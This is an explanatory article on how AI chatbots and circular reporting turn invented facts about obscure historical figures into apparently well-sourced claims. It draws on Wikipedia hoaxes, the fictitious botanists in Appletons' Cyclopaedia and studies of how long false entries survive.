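# How AI models spread invented facts about obscure historical figures, and whether the record can be corrected

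## How an invented fact comes to look well sourced

The historical record is everything that survives from the past and can serve as evidence about it, such as letters, parish registers, newspapers, inscriptions, photographs, recordings and written recollections. It is very uneven. Thousands of documents bear on any head of state, while most people who ever lived left only a few entries in other people's paperwork, or nothing. An obscure figure is a person, living or dead, about whom only a few independent sources exist. A source is independent when its information does not come from the other sources being compared.

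False claims about obscure figures are an old problem. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new source of these claims and a quick way to copy them. A model's guess can end up on several web pages that agree with one another, and a later reader has few other documents to check them against.

Suppose an imaginary schoolteacher appears in three documents: an 1832 baptism register, an 1861 census return and a two-line newspaper notice of her death. Different people made them for different purposes, so together they are about as strong as evidence from three documents can be that she existed. They are weaker evidence of her age, because the census-taker and the newspaper may both have relied on what she used to tell people. A historian therefore has to judge whether the sources are independent for each claim separately.

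Now suppose somebody writes that she published a handbook of mosses in 1871, and that this claim is false and has no basis in any source. Such a claim is a fabrication, whether a person or a model invented it. The three documents don't contradict it, because a baptism register and a census would never have mentioned a book and the death notice was too short to. An uncontradicted claim looks solid to a casual reader, even though a lack of contradiction is what we should expect when there are only three documents about a person.

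### Citogenesis

Circular reporting occurs when a claim appears to have several sources that all derive from a single origin. When it runs through Wikipedia, it is called citogenesis, a pun on the biological term cytogenesis. The name comes from the xkcd webcomic *Citogenesis* (2011), in which the cartoonist Randall Munroe drew the process in four steps.

1. A user makes up a fact and types it into Wikipedia. In Munroe's example, Steven Chu, the future US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project.
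2. A rushed writer checks Wikipedia for a summary of the subject and puts the detail into a news story about Chu's testimony to Congress.
3. Readers who doubt the detail look it up on Wikipedia, find it there and ask for somebody to check it. An editor comes across the news story and cites it in support.
4. Other writers now have a real source, so they repeat the fact, and their articles supply more citations.

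The invented claim gains a source at the third step, even though everyone involved acts reasonably. The readers were right to be suspicious, and the editor did look for a published source. But the editor confirmed only that a published source contained the claim, not where its writer had got it, so an attempt at verification turned an unsourced sentence into a sourced one. The dates would have revealed this, because the Wikipedia edit came before the news story, but few people compare dates, and many web pages have no reliable date. A hoax about the inventor of the electric toaster got into the news media this way, and Wikipedia articles then cited the coverage.

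### What a model learns and what it looks up

A model's training data is the text it learns from before its release. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, only the numbers remain. They hold a great deal of information about the world, but no index links a given statement to the document it came from. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives this lack of traceability as one reason errors are so hard to audit.

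The same procedure explains hallucination, in which a model fabricates something without being asked to. If the schoolteacher appears once in the training data, the model has learned a lot about what biographies of Victorian schoolteachers usually contain, but almost nothing about this schoolteacher. It may still produce a fluent sentence with a plausible birthplace.

In retrieval, a model searches the web or a database while it answers. The model writes search queries, a search system returns pages, and the model composes its answer with the text of those pages as input. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, distinguish four things that can happen to a page: the answer may use its content and link to it, use its content without a link, link to it without using its content, or leave it out. A claim is harder to trace when the answer uses a page's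 content without a link. Even when there is a link, the reader of a finished answer can't see, as they could on an ordinary results page, that the search found only two blogs and a forum.

Retrieval helps a lot when good pages exist, but most obscure figures are data voids, subjects on which a search finds little or no reliable material. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates the idea with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated weather, property and directory listings. A new website with a little search optimization could have reached that first page fairly easily, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led to a visit to the second page.

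There is some evidence that data voids matter more than contaminated training data, at least for one sort of falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked false claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers contained links to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and almost all of these answered narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. The audit was small, used models from early 2025, and did not test other explanations directly. Still, questions about obscure figures also tend to be narrow and to concern details that no reputable outlet has covered.

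An invented fact can reach a model's answer in several ways. It may be in the training data or on a page the model retrieves, or the model may make it up while answering. The user may also include it in the question ("which mosses did her 1871 handbook cover?") and get an answer that builds on it. An error that came only from retrieval should disappear from answers once the page is gone from the search results, but one that came from training can persist until the developer retrains, modifies or withdraws the model.

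An invented fact from an AI model does no harm to the historical record if one person reads it and forgets it, but it can start to do harm once somebody publishes it.

### Once around the loop

Suppose a local-history blogger asks a chatbot for a paragraph on the schoolteacher, and the answer mentions the moss handbook. The blogger posts the paragraph. A journalist writing about women in botany finds the post and mentions the handbook in an article. A Wikipedia editor adds a sentence about the handbook and cites the article. Then a developer collects web text to train its next model, including the post, the article and the encyclopedia entry, which all agree. The new model can now mention the handbook without searching. If it does run a search, it finds three pages that seem to confirm the claim.

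This is Munroe's process with a model in place of the inventive user, and with one more step, because the result goes back into the kind of system that produced it. The cycle in which model output is published, collected and used to train later models is the retraining loop. (Researchers also study it as a cause of model collapse, the loss of rare content in models trained repeatedly on model output.)

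Three reports each document one link in the loop. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the link from model to publication, with a large-scale study of citations of non-existent works. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* covers the link from model to encyclopedia. It describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators and automates most of their work with language models. Errors got into the resulting articles, and Wikipedia's editors imposed restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* covers the last link, from encyclopedia back to model. It relays tests by The Guardian in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's models write, for uncommon topics such as details about the British historian Sir Richard Evans. GPT-5.2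 retrieved this material, which doesn't establish that Grokipedia's text was in its training data. Because the three reports concern different claims, they make the full loop credible but don't follow any one fabrication all the way round.

### Why three copies count as one source

Under Bayes' rule, a source multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the source is to contain the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds begin at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each independent source is four times more likely to contain the claim if it is true. One source then brings the odds to 1 to 1, a second to 4 to 1, and a third to 16 to 1.

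Someone copying a claim from an earlier source will repeat it whether it is true or false, so the copy multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

| Sources found | Probability if all are independent | Probability if the rest copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |

The middle column assumes that a source's report depends on the fact in question and is not influenced by other sources' reports. Bovens and Hartmann state this strict condition in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. In the mathematics of *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a paraphrase, like a verbatim copy, adds no evidence beyond its origin. Someone who meets a hundred claims, each backed by three copies, and mistakes the copies for independent sources is using the wrong column. They will expect about six of the claims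 to be false, but about fifty will be.

Real cases often fall in between. If the second writer copies but also checks, and would drop a false claim one time in five, the multiplier is 1.25 and the probability rises from 50% to about 56%. A hallucination can be worse than the table suggests, because the multiplier of four assumes that the first report depended at least partly on the facts. If a model would have mentioned the moss handbook whether or not it existed, even the first report has a multiplier of 1, and the probability stays at 20% however many pages repeat the claim.

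Independent sources can contradict a false claim about a famous person, but no such sources exist for the schoolteacher. Suppose a claim has a 50% probability of being true, and three independent sources then contradict it. If each is four times as likely to contradict the claim when it is false as when it is true, the probability drops to about 1.5%.

Readers can discount copied accounts if they can identify them. Historians look for accounts that give the same details in the same order, since separate observers nearly always differ somewhere. Shared mistakes are another clue, and *Data Fusion* (2015) presents a statistical test for copying based on them. The more false values two sources have in common, the more likely it is that one copied the other. But the test needs a way to tell which values are false, and with an obscure figure that is usually what is in doubt.

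Language models also remove the similar wording that can reveal copying. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran copy-detection software over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. On a test set of 200 articles, the software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that even the best method cannot always tell copying from independent confirmation using the reports alone, because identical reports can arise either way. Telling them apart in every case requires knowing where the information in each report came from.

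Models that weigh evidence are easily misled. Metales and colleagues gave four models claims about invented people, whom no model could know anything about. With one supporting news report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims; with three identical reprints under different outlets' names, it accepted 71%. phi4's acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at about the same rates, so they were responding to the reports rather than to whether the claims were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim after a note explained that the reprints all came from one wire story, but the note had little effect on the two smaller models, and reprints on the open web carry no such note. None of the four is a current leading model.

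For the same reason, asking a second chatbot is a weak check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that systems that share a model family or a collection of source documents may provide far less independent information than a reader would expect from the number of answers.

### Three senses of "permanent"

An error like the schoolteacher's handbook could be permanent in any of three senses, and people who worry about permanence can mean different ones.

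An invented fact could go undetected if nobody with access to the right documents ever has a reason to check it. A single curious archivist could disprove it in an afternoon.

The invented fact could be detected and still remain uncorrected. The archivist finds the publisher's complete catalogue for 1871, which contains no such book, and Wikipedia's editors delete the sentence. But the blog post stays up, the journalist has moved on to other work, and models trained before the deletion still mention the handbook. The difficulty is getting the correction to every copy. Deletion also leaves a gap. Golebiewski and boyd argued that removing bad content doesn't fix a data void, because new bad content can fill it unless somebody supplies something better.

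Or the claim could be undecidable, meaning that no surviving source could settle it. Suppose the publisher's records burned and no library from the period kept a full catalogue. A researcher might still trace the claim to a chatbot's answer, which would be well worth doing because it would remove all the apparent support. But the claim would then be only as likely as it was before anyone made it. For a detail as specific as a moss handbook in 1871, the odds are very low, and a careful historian would leave it out. The odds are not zero, because the record would look the same if she had written the book and every copy had been lost.

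## Documented cases in print and on Wikipedia

Long before language models existed, people invented obscure figures, copied them from one another and mistook the copies for confirmation. The most instructive case in print is an American reference work of the 1880s, because a botanist publicly debunked fourteen of its invented figures and gave his reasons.

### The botanists who never lived

*Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography* contains biographies of people who never existed, most of them European scientists who supposedly toured Latin America before the early nineteenth century. D. Appleton and Company of New York published the work in six volumes between 1887 and 1889, with entries on more than 20,000 people from across the Americas. Readers treated it as authoritative for decades.

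The publisher made this easy by letting contributors propose their own subjects, paying more for longer articles, and generally checking only the form of submissions, as the Museum of Hoaxes' *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography* explains. The articles are unsigned, but Jackson Williams, in *Appletons' Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax* (2021), names two suspected contributors, a con man called William Tenner and an out-of-work consular agent called Hermann Ritter. Ritter took charge of the Latin American articles from the third volume on, and the first two volumes contain only four of the known inventions. The timing suggests that Ritter may have been involved, but nobody has proved who wrote the invented articles.

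John Hendley Barnhart, of the New York Botanical Garden, noticed suspicious entries as early as 1909, while he was compiling a card index of botanists. The index eventually held more than 20,000 cards, according to The Daily Gardener's *John Hendley Barnhart*. Few other readers could have known that a man credited with a four-volume flora of Brazil should also appear in other sources.

Barnhart waited ten years before publishing *Some Fictitious Botanists* (Barnhart, 1919). In it, he explained that the entries had done no particular harm at first but had recently begun to affect the literature of scientific biography and bibliography. He didn't name the publications that had relied on them, so we can learn a good deal from this case about how the inventions were discovered, but very little about who copied them.

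He reprinted the fourteen entries with comments in brackets. Gustav Kehr, supposedly born in 1581, was the least plausible. His entry lists a 1632 book on the "criptogamae" of Brazil, about a century before Linnaeus coined the word "cryptogamia". Lorenz Kerckhove is said to have got to know the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt in the United States in 1802, but Humboldt spent that year in the Andes. Friedrich Nascher is said to have written a history of the breadfruit tree in 1758, after a career in the American tropics, but the tree didn't reach tropical America until 1793. Jacques du Vivier, whose entry says he was born in 1720, would have been about sixteen when he sailed as secretary to a French scientific expedition.

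In each of these cases, an invented life had run into a well-documented person, plant or event. The moss handbook that somebody attributed to the imaginary schoolteacher doesn't run into anything. Barnhart had no such collision to point to for four of the fourteen botanists, and his comment on each was just "Wholly fictitious." (He could have found one. Stanislas de la Ramée supposedly went to Peru in 1783 to study a cholera epidemic, and the Museum of Hoaxes points out, about another of the invented Frenchmen, that epidemic cholera first broke out in South America in 1835.)

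For these four, the argument rested on missing evidence. The fourteen entries list 69 titles in 125 volumes, some of them monumental, and Barnhart reported that none was in any of the world's great libraries. This is much stronger evidence than the absence of a moss handbook from three documents about a schoolteacher. Libraries buy a four-volume flora and other botanists cite it, so a real one would almost certainly have left a trace, while a small local handbook might not.

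The entries also resembled each other, which was hard to see while they were hundreds of pages apart but became obvious once Barnhart printed them together. The same titles recurred with slight changes, and so did the same career: a mission to South America, a valuable collection, and a professorship or academy membership at home.

Some of the entries even include an excuse for the missing evidence. According to his entry, Giuseppe Igolino found the key to the Mexican hieroglyphs but lost the manuscript in a shipwreck. Charles-Albert Zénon de Rouvroy, whom Jackson Williams discusses, supposedly wrote a curious history of Louisiana, nearly every copy of which was destroyed by the financier John Law. Such details ought to make a reader more suspicious, although real manuscripts have also been lost in shipwrecks.

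Barnhart left out four other botanists, Davila, Goicoechea, Pereira and Pierola, because he thought there might be room for doubt. Researchers exposed one of them as an invention in 1938 and another only in 2025, but the remaining two were obscure but real botanists. If Barnhart had taken his failure to find a man as proof that the man never lived, he would have wrongly dismissed two real people as inventions.

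He said he could vouch only for the botanists. Other people found the rest, often in their own fields. Margaret Castle Schindler of Goucher College brought the number to 47 in 1937, although by then researchers had systematically checked only the letters H and V. A year later Joseph Cantillon, writing in a Jesuit journal, identified 43 invented Jesuits. Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles in "Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography"*, counted 84 forgeries that earlier writers had found and added four. The list now stands at 146, with six more under suspicion, and the Museum of Hoaxes puts the number of suspicious entries above 200.

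The Gale Research Company still reprinted the whole work in 1968, 49 years after Barnhart's article and 31 years after Schindler's in the *American Historical Review*. According to the Museum of Hoaxes, Gale left every invented biography in place and printed no warning.

An invented person can also enter the literature by honest mistake. In 1887 the Czech physician Jaroslav Hlava published an article on amoebic dysentery titled "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"). Writers who knew no Czech took the title for the author's name and credited the article to a Dr O. Uplavici. Anyone who could read the original title could have caught the error. The biologist Clifford Dobell published an account of it in 1938, in which he gave the doctor's dates as 1887–1938.

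### Augustus Buell's invented sources

The journalist Augustus Buell (1847–1904) invented documents more often than he invented people. His subjects were famous, but many of his inventions concern poorly documented periods of their lives, such as Andrew Jackson's boyhood in the Carolinas, when the future president was still obscure.

Buell first invented facts about himself. His 1890 memoir of his service as an artilleryman in the Civil War includes a vivid account of the Battle of Gettysburg, but his enlistment record shows that he joined the army seven weeks after the battle. He later wrote biographies of the naval commander John Paul Jones (1900), the colonial official Sir William Johnson (1903), and William Penn and Jackson (both 1904).

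*Beware of Augustus C. Buell, He's a Fraud* (2011), a post by the historian Mark Cheathem on the blog Jacksonian America, describes some of Buell's methods. Buell quoted Andrew Jackson's wife, Rachel, from sources that didn't exist, with better grammar and punctuation than her own. He described the young Jackson reading the Declaration of Independence aloud to his illiterate neighbours. He also relied on the diary of David Buell, a supposed ancestor who had served under Jackson in the War of 1812, but there is no record of such a person.

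Critics soon challenged Buell's biography of Jones. Mrs Reginald de Koven, who had studied Jones's life, attacked it in the *New York Times* in 1906. Readers trusted Buell's Jackson biography for much longer. Milton Hamilton, who had to deal with Buell's claims about Sir William Johnson when he edited Johnson's papers, published a general exposure of Buell in 1956. By then Marquis James's life of Jackson had won the 1938 Pulitzer Prize, and Hamilton held James partly responsible for Buell's continuing authority.

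Buell's fabrications continued to circulate after Hamilton's article. In 2001 Hendrik Booraem listed 21 of them about Jackson's early years and noted that historians seemed to have missed Hamilton's warning. James C. Curtis and David Hackett Fischer had repeated some of the false stories, and so had the *Dictionary of North Carolina Biography*. Cheathem checked recent biographies of Jackson and found that John Buchanan, Sean Wilentz and Jon Meacham had avoided Buell, but H. W. Brands had cited him twelve times in six chapters and recommended him as "especially useful" on the early years.

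But a biographer can take one of Buell's stories from a respectable intermediary and never learn where it started, so checking the footnotes for his name isn't enough. Cheathem wrote that he had been careful to ignore Buell since reading Booraem, or at least hoped he had, because the stories are now so much a part of Jackson lore that it can be hard to recognize Buell as their source.

Buell composed a statement on the qualifications of a naval officer, partly by rewriting real letters, and attributed it to Jones. Students at the US Naval Academy learned it as Jones's words. Boston 1775's *The Great Truth about Augustus C. Buell* (2016) recounts that the Academy kept teaching the text after it was exposed but, early this century, changed the attribution to Buell and the date to 1900. That seems a good solution, because the statement is sound evidence of what an American writer in 1900 thought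 a naval officer should be, though worthless as evidence about Jones. SNAC's *Buell, Augustus C., 1847-1904*, an entry in a directory of people in archival collections, also puts a warning where researchers will see it. It describes Buell's memoir as fraudulent and his biographies of Jones and Jackson as mostly fabricated.

### The inventor of the toaster

In 1993, eight years before Wikipedia opened, Dobson could still describe the Appletons' affair as perhaps the only case of invented people getting into an encyclopedia.

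On 6 February 2012 a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned engineering students not to use Wikipedia as a source, mentioning that his friend Maddy Kennedy had edited the article on toasters to name himself as the inventor. One of the students, whom the BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) calls Alex, replaced Kennedy's name with that of Alan MacMasters, a friend in the next seat, and added that the invention took place in Edinburgh in 1893. The claim this replaced was also a student joke, and Alex told the BBC that none of them knew who had invented the toaster.

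The *Daily Mirror* soon listed the MacMasters toaster among great British inventions. In February 2013, a year after the first edit, Alex wrote a separate Wikipedia article on MacMasters, with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. It was a hoax article, an encyclopedia article about a person, thing or event that never existed. Partly to see what he could get away with, he went on to add that MacMasters had helped to light the London Underground and that his toaster had contributed to one of Britain's first fatal appliance fires. When newspapers or websites repeated one of these details, Alex cited them in the article.

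This differs from the process in Munroe's cartoon in that the cartoon's editor honestly believes the citation is a source, whereas Alex knew the journalists were repeating information he had made up. To others, a dishonest citation like his looks the same as an honest one. Other editors, who presumably believed the story, also extended the article.

Over the next decade, more than a dozen books in several languages named MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster. A Scottish primary school held a day in his memory, when children painted slices of toast and built toasters out of blocks. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website cited the electric toaster as proof of Scottish inventiveness. A chef created a dessert in his honour on BBC television. When the Bank of England asked the public in 2018 to nominate a scientist for the £50 note, MacMasters was among 989 eligible names drawn from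 227,299 nominations, according to *Alan MacMasters hoax*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Bank later dropped him after extra checks.

Evidence about the real history of toasters existed the whole time. Frank Shailor applied on behalf of General Electric in 1909 for what several of the BBC's informants regard as the first patent on a commercially successful electric toaster, and a Canadian museum group owns two of the machines. But a curator who knew about Shailor would not have seen a contradiction, because Alex had written that the MacMasters toaster was a commercial failure. That claim also explained the lack of surviving examples, much as the shipwreck had explained the loss of Igolino's manuscript.

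In July 2022 a teacher in Kent mentioned MacMasters in class. Adam, a fifteen-year-old pupil studying photography, thought the picture on Wikipedia looked edited. He posted his suspicion on a Reddit forum about Wikipedia vandalism, still thinking that MacMasters was real and only the picture was fake. Readers took the post to Wikipediocracy, a site that scrutinizes Wikipedia, and within 24 hours editors had nominated the article for deletion. Editors added a hoax label within a week, and in September they redirected the page to an article on hoaxes.

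Wikipedia dealt with its own copy within days once somebody reported the hoax in the right place. That report took more than ten years to come, although Alan MacMasters, an aerospace engineer in London, and his friends had known about the hoax all along. The hoaxer later claimed that awareness of the joke had been "widespread". He is not a very reliable source, but if he was right, many people knew the article was false and none of them got it removed. The printed books still name MacMasters.

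### The wrong year for a watch

Wikipedia's editors can know about an error and still have trouble correcting it. The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, has sold all over the world, but few people have written about when it first went on sale. In 2009 somebody gave the year as 1991 in its Wikipedia article, and a BBC article repeated that date in 2011. Primary sources confirmed more than once that the correct year was 1989.

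Wikipedia kept the BBC's year anyway. It asks editors to rely on published sources that readers can look up, and prefers secondary ones, such as news reports, from outlets with a reputation for checking facts. Private correspondence doesn't qualify. The rule is sensible, since without it Alex could have claimed to have a letter from the MacMasters family. But under it editors judge a source by its general reliability, and here the question was where the BBC had got the year. If the year came from Wikipedia, the BBC article added no evidence for it, however careful the BBC usually is.

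In 2019 KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, used the watch as an example of citogenesis in a news report. The report gave editors a published source for 1989, so they restored the correct year and cited KSNV. The correction depended on a journalist taking an interest in the error itself, and few wrong dates get that attention.

Deleted claims can also return. In 2007 an editor added to Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". Somebody removed the sentence in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source dated 2011, and the linguist Ben Zimmer didn't trace it to the original edit until 2023. The Canadian usage was invented, but books have used "fluffle" since the 2010s, so it is now arguably a real word, whereas an invented biography stays false however often people repeat it.

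### A war in Goa and a silver mine in Russia

The "Bicholim conflict" was an English Wikipedia article about an invented war of 1640–41 between the Portuguese in Goa and the Maratha Empire. It appeared in 2007 and within months was rated a "good article", a rank that an editor awards after reviewing an article against a list of quality criteria. The review missed an anachronism, since historians usually date the Maratha Empire from 1674. The article's footnotes protected it until late 2012, when an editor looked for the cited books and discovered that they didn't exist.

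A woman using the name Zhemao invented a large body of Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* mentions her work among the hoaxes that came to light in 2022. She wrote more than 200 articles that linked to one another, so a reader who doubted a battle in one could find its generals and aftermath in several others. The Chinese novelist Yifan came across her account of a great silver mine at Kashin while looking for material for a book. He asked Russian speakers about it, and they couldn't find the sources she had cited.

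In both cases the references discouraged readers from checking. A footnote to a scholarly book, especially one in a foreign language, suggests that somebody has already done the research. And because the works were so hard to obtain, readers who couldn't find them could assume that was the reason, rather than suspect the references.

### What it took to expose them

None of these fabrications fell because a new document turned up about the person or event in question. The evidence came from somewhere else, such as the history of the word "cryptogamia", Humboldt's itinerary, an enlistment date or the catalogues of libraries. A false statement about an obscure figure may go unchallenged by every document about that figure and still conflict with what we know about other people, places and things. The more detail a fabricator adds, the more chances there are to find such a conflict. (The moss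 handbook, with one title and one year, offers very few.)

MacMasters was a partial exception, since the faked photograph was part of the article about him. Spotting the fake proved only that the picture was false, but it gave people a reason to look further. They then made the more damaging discovery that no source for the man was older than the Wikipedia edit. Unlike a printed encyclopedia, Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, so Zimmer could name the year in which the fluffle was invented. We still can't be sure who wrote the false biographies in the Appletons' volumes, more than 130 years after the volumes came out.

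Exposing Buell's life of Jones took very little luck, because Jones was famous and other people were studying him. The first detailed attack came within six years, and Hamilton came to Buell through ordinary editing work. Barnhart's case took more luck, since few people ever set out to index every botanist, but anyone who did would have found the same fourteen names. The end of the toaster hoax was much closer to pure chance. A teacher happened to mention MacMasters to a boy who knew about edited photographs, and the boy posted his doubts where people who scrutinize Wikipedia would see them. Luck also played a part with Yifan, who was looking for material for a novel.

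Living people, unlike dead ones, can sometimes correct false claims about themselves. In 2014 an anonymous editor added a claim to the comedian Dave Gorman's Wikipedia article that he had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned the claim, the citation supporting it was a newspaper article published after the edit. Gorman denied the story on his own television show, a platform most people don't have.

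These cases don't show how common such fabrications are, because we know only about the ones that were exposed. Input notes that citogenesis is so hard to detect that its prevalence is practically impossible to know. The exposed cases are probably not typical either, since many contain a joke or a boast that gave somebody a reason to check. Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god who stayed on Wikipedia until 2015 and appeared in several published books, had a name suspiciously like "Jared Owens". The Berlin journalist Andreas Kopietz confessed to making up a nickname for a local street on Wikipedia, which the media had then adopted.

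The count of invented entries in Appletons' is the closest thing here to a measurement. It has risen from 14 to 47, then 88, then 146 as people have looked harder, which suggests that more remain. The remaining entries are likely to be the duller ones. Barnhart would probably have missed an invented botanist with a single pamphlet, plausible dates and no famous friends, and that entry would be missing from all four totals.

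## How long false entries survive on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records the date of every edit, so once someone identifies a false entry, researchers can work out how long it lasted and estimate how many people opened it. Several groups have done this for the English edition. The typical lifetimes they found range from less than an hour to nearly four years, mostly because they counted different kinds of error.

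### Deleted hoax articles

The largest count, in *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), covers 21,218 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted after a discussion. Since November 2007, trusted editors have reviewed, or "patrolled", new articles, and they reach 80% of them within an hour. The researchers measured how long each hoax survived from this first review until somebody flagged it.

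| Time since first review | Hoaxes not yet flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 day | 8% |
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 4% |
| 1 year | about 1% |

Most hoaxes therefore fail almost immediately. Conditional survival measures the prospects of the rest. It is the probability that a hoax will last for a further period, given how long it has already lasted. Since 8% of hoaxes outlive their first day and 4% outlive a month, a hoax that gets through its first day has about a 50% chance of lasting more than a month. Its chance of lasting a year is 18%, compared with about 1% for a new hoax.

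Hoaxes also become much less likely to be discovered as they age. Editors flag about 10% of day-old hoaxes over the following day. At that rate, only 4% would last another 30 days, but 50% do. If half of the remaining hoaxes kept disappearing every month, about one in 4,000 would last a year.

A hoax may become less likely to be caught as it ages, because the patrollers have moved on and, as with the toaster, other publications have started to repeat it. It's also possible that no individual hoax becomes less likely to be caught, and that the old ones are the subtle ones because editors removed the obvious ones on the first day. Survival figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Kumar and colleagues add that a hoax may last because it is skilful, or because a patroller was careless and hardly anyone saw it afterwards.

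Most of these articles had few readers. The 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, slightly below the 3.5 for real articles created on the same days. Longer-lived hoaxes tended to get fewer views per day, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed). They still collected more views in total than short-lived hoaxes, and 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000. The totals would be about the same if a hoax only needed a certain number of readers before one of them objected.

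The researchers also used five months of server logs to find which pages had sent readers to the hoaxes. The average hoax had 1.1 incoming links that anybody followed, including links from other Wikipedia articles, and 84% had at most one. However, this method would miss a newspaper that repeated a false claim without linking to Wikipedia, and one such newspaper is enough for citogenesis.

### Telling a hoax from a real article

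To test how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes, Kumar and colleagues chose 64 that had lasted at least a month with at least five views a day. They matched these with 64 real articles of similar length and formatting, made 320 pairs of one hoax and one real article, and asked ten paid raters per pair to pick the hoax without searching the web. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was more often the longer one.

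The hoaxes that fooled the most raters were often elaborate articles about invented people. Raters also doubted some genuine articles, correctly judging the one on DXMM, a radio station in the southern Philippines, to be real only 31% of the time.

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, picked the hoax in 86% of the same pairs. When the researchers let it use only the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than chance. Its advantage came from information outside the article, such as the author's editing history, how closely the linked articles were connected to one another, and whether other Wikipedia articles had mentioned the subject before.

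Hoaxers seem to have tried to fake those earlier mentions. About a quarter of the successful hoaxes with an earlier mention got their first one less than an hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5% of real articles. Anonymous users added 45% of the first mentions for successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for real articles. The researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers.

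The researchers then ran the classifier over Wikipedia's whole history. The hoaxes it found included an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had lasted six years and 11 months.

This kind of screening can harm obscure figures who did exist. Editors wrongly flagged 960 articles as hoaxes and later cleared them. In the researchers' sample, these articles had a median of three links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with 12 for real articles that nobody had flagged, and their authors were more often newcomers. A local historian's first article, about a schoolteacher whom no other article mentions, would look suspicious for the same reasons.

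In *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) tried to detect hoaxes mainly from their text. Their dataset contains 311 known hoaxes and about 30,000 real articles on similar subjects. The writing in the two sets is almost indistinguishable, with a median sentence length of 22 words in the hoaxes and 21 in the real articles, and nearly the same reading difficulty.

They trained nine fairly small language models on this dataset and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed hoaxes and false alarms. The best, RoBERTa-large, scored 0.84 with two real articles for every hoax and 0.79 with a hundred. Most of the others did much worse as real articles became more common, and BERT-base's score fell from 0.55 to 0.32. Undiscovered hoaxes are probably far rarer than one in a hundred on Wikipedia itself, so a tool like this would raise many false alarms there. But RoBERTa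 dates from 2019, and it classified each article from its text alone. A current model with web search might do much better, at least when there is relevant information online.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also obtained the edit histories of 164 hoaxes. Edits clustered at the beginning and end of a hoax's life, with very few in between, while real articles got bursts of editing throughout. The final cluster comes mostly from the deletion process, so it can't help anybody find an undiscovered hoax. The long gap between clusters might help, but plenty of accurate articles about obscure people must also go years without an edit.

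### Citations of retracted papers

Studies of deleted hoaxes can only include hoaxes that editors have found. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by studying Wikipedia citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn. Retraction Watch lists retractions in a public database, so the researchers could look for these citations whether or not any editor had noticed the problem.

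Researchers found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 Wikipedia pages. In 28.4% of cases, the page had mentioned the retraction from the start. The other 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of them before the paper was retracted and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction.

The researchers left out 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the formal retraction and followed the other 762. When data collection ended in October 2024, 278 of these were still uncorrected, so only the minimum time each would last was known. Statisticians call such cases censored, and survival analysis is a set of methods for using them. Leaving them out would make errors look too short-lived, because the longest-lasting ones would be missing.

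Suppose we follow four false citations. Editors correct one after one year and another after three years. The other two are still there when we stop watching, one after two years and the other after five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Shi and colleagues used, calculates the fraction of citations under observation that survived each correction, then multiplies these fractions. Three of the four survived the first correction. We were watching only two at the time of the second, and one survived, so the estimated share lasting beyond three years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. The estimate first falls below half at three years, so that is the estimated median lifetime. If we had counted only the two corrected citations, the median would have been two years.

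By this method, the median time for the retracted papers was 1,344 days (3.68 years), counted from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The median ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. The oldest uncorrected citation had been a problem for more than 16 years.

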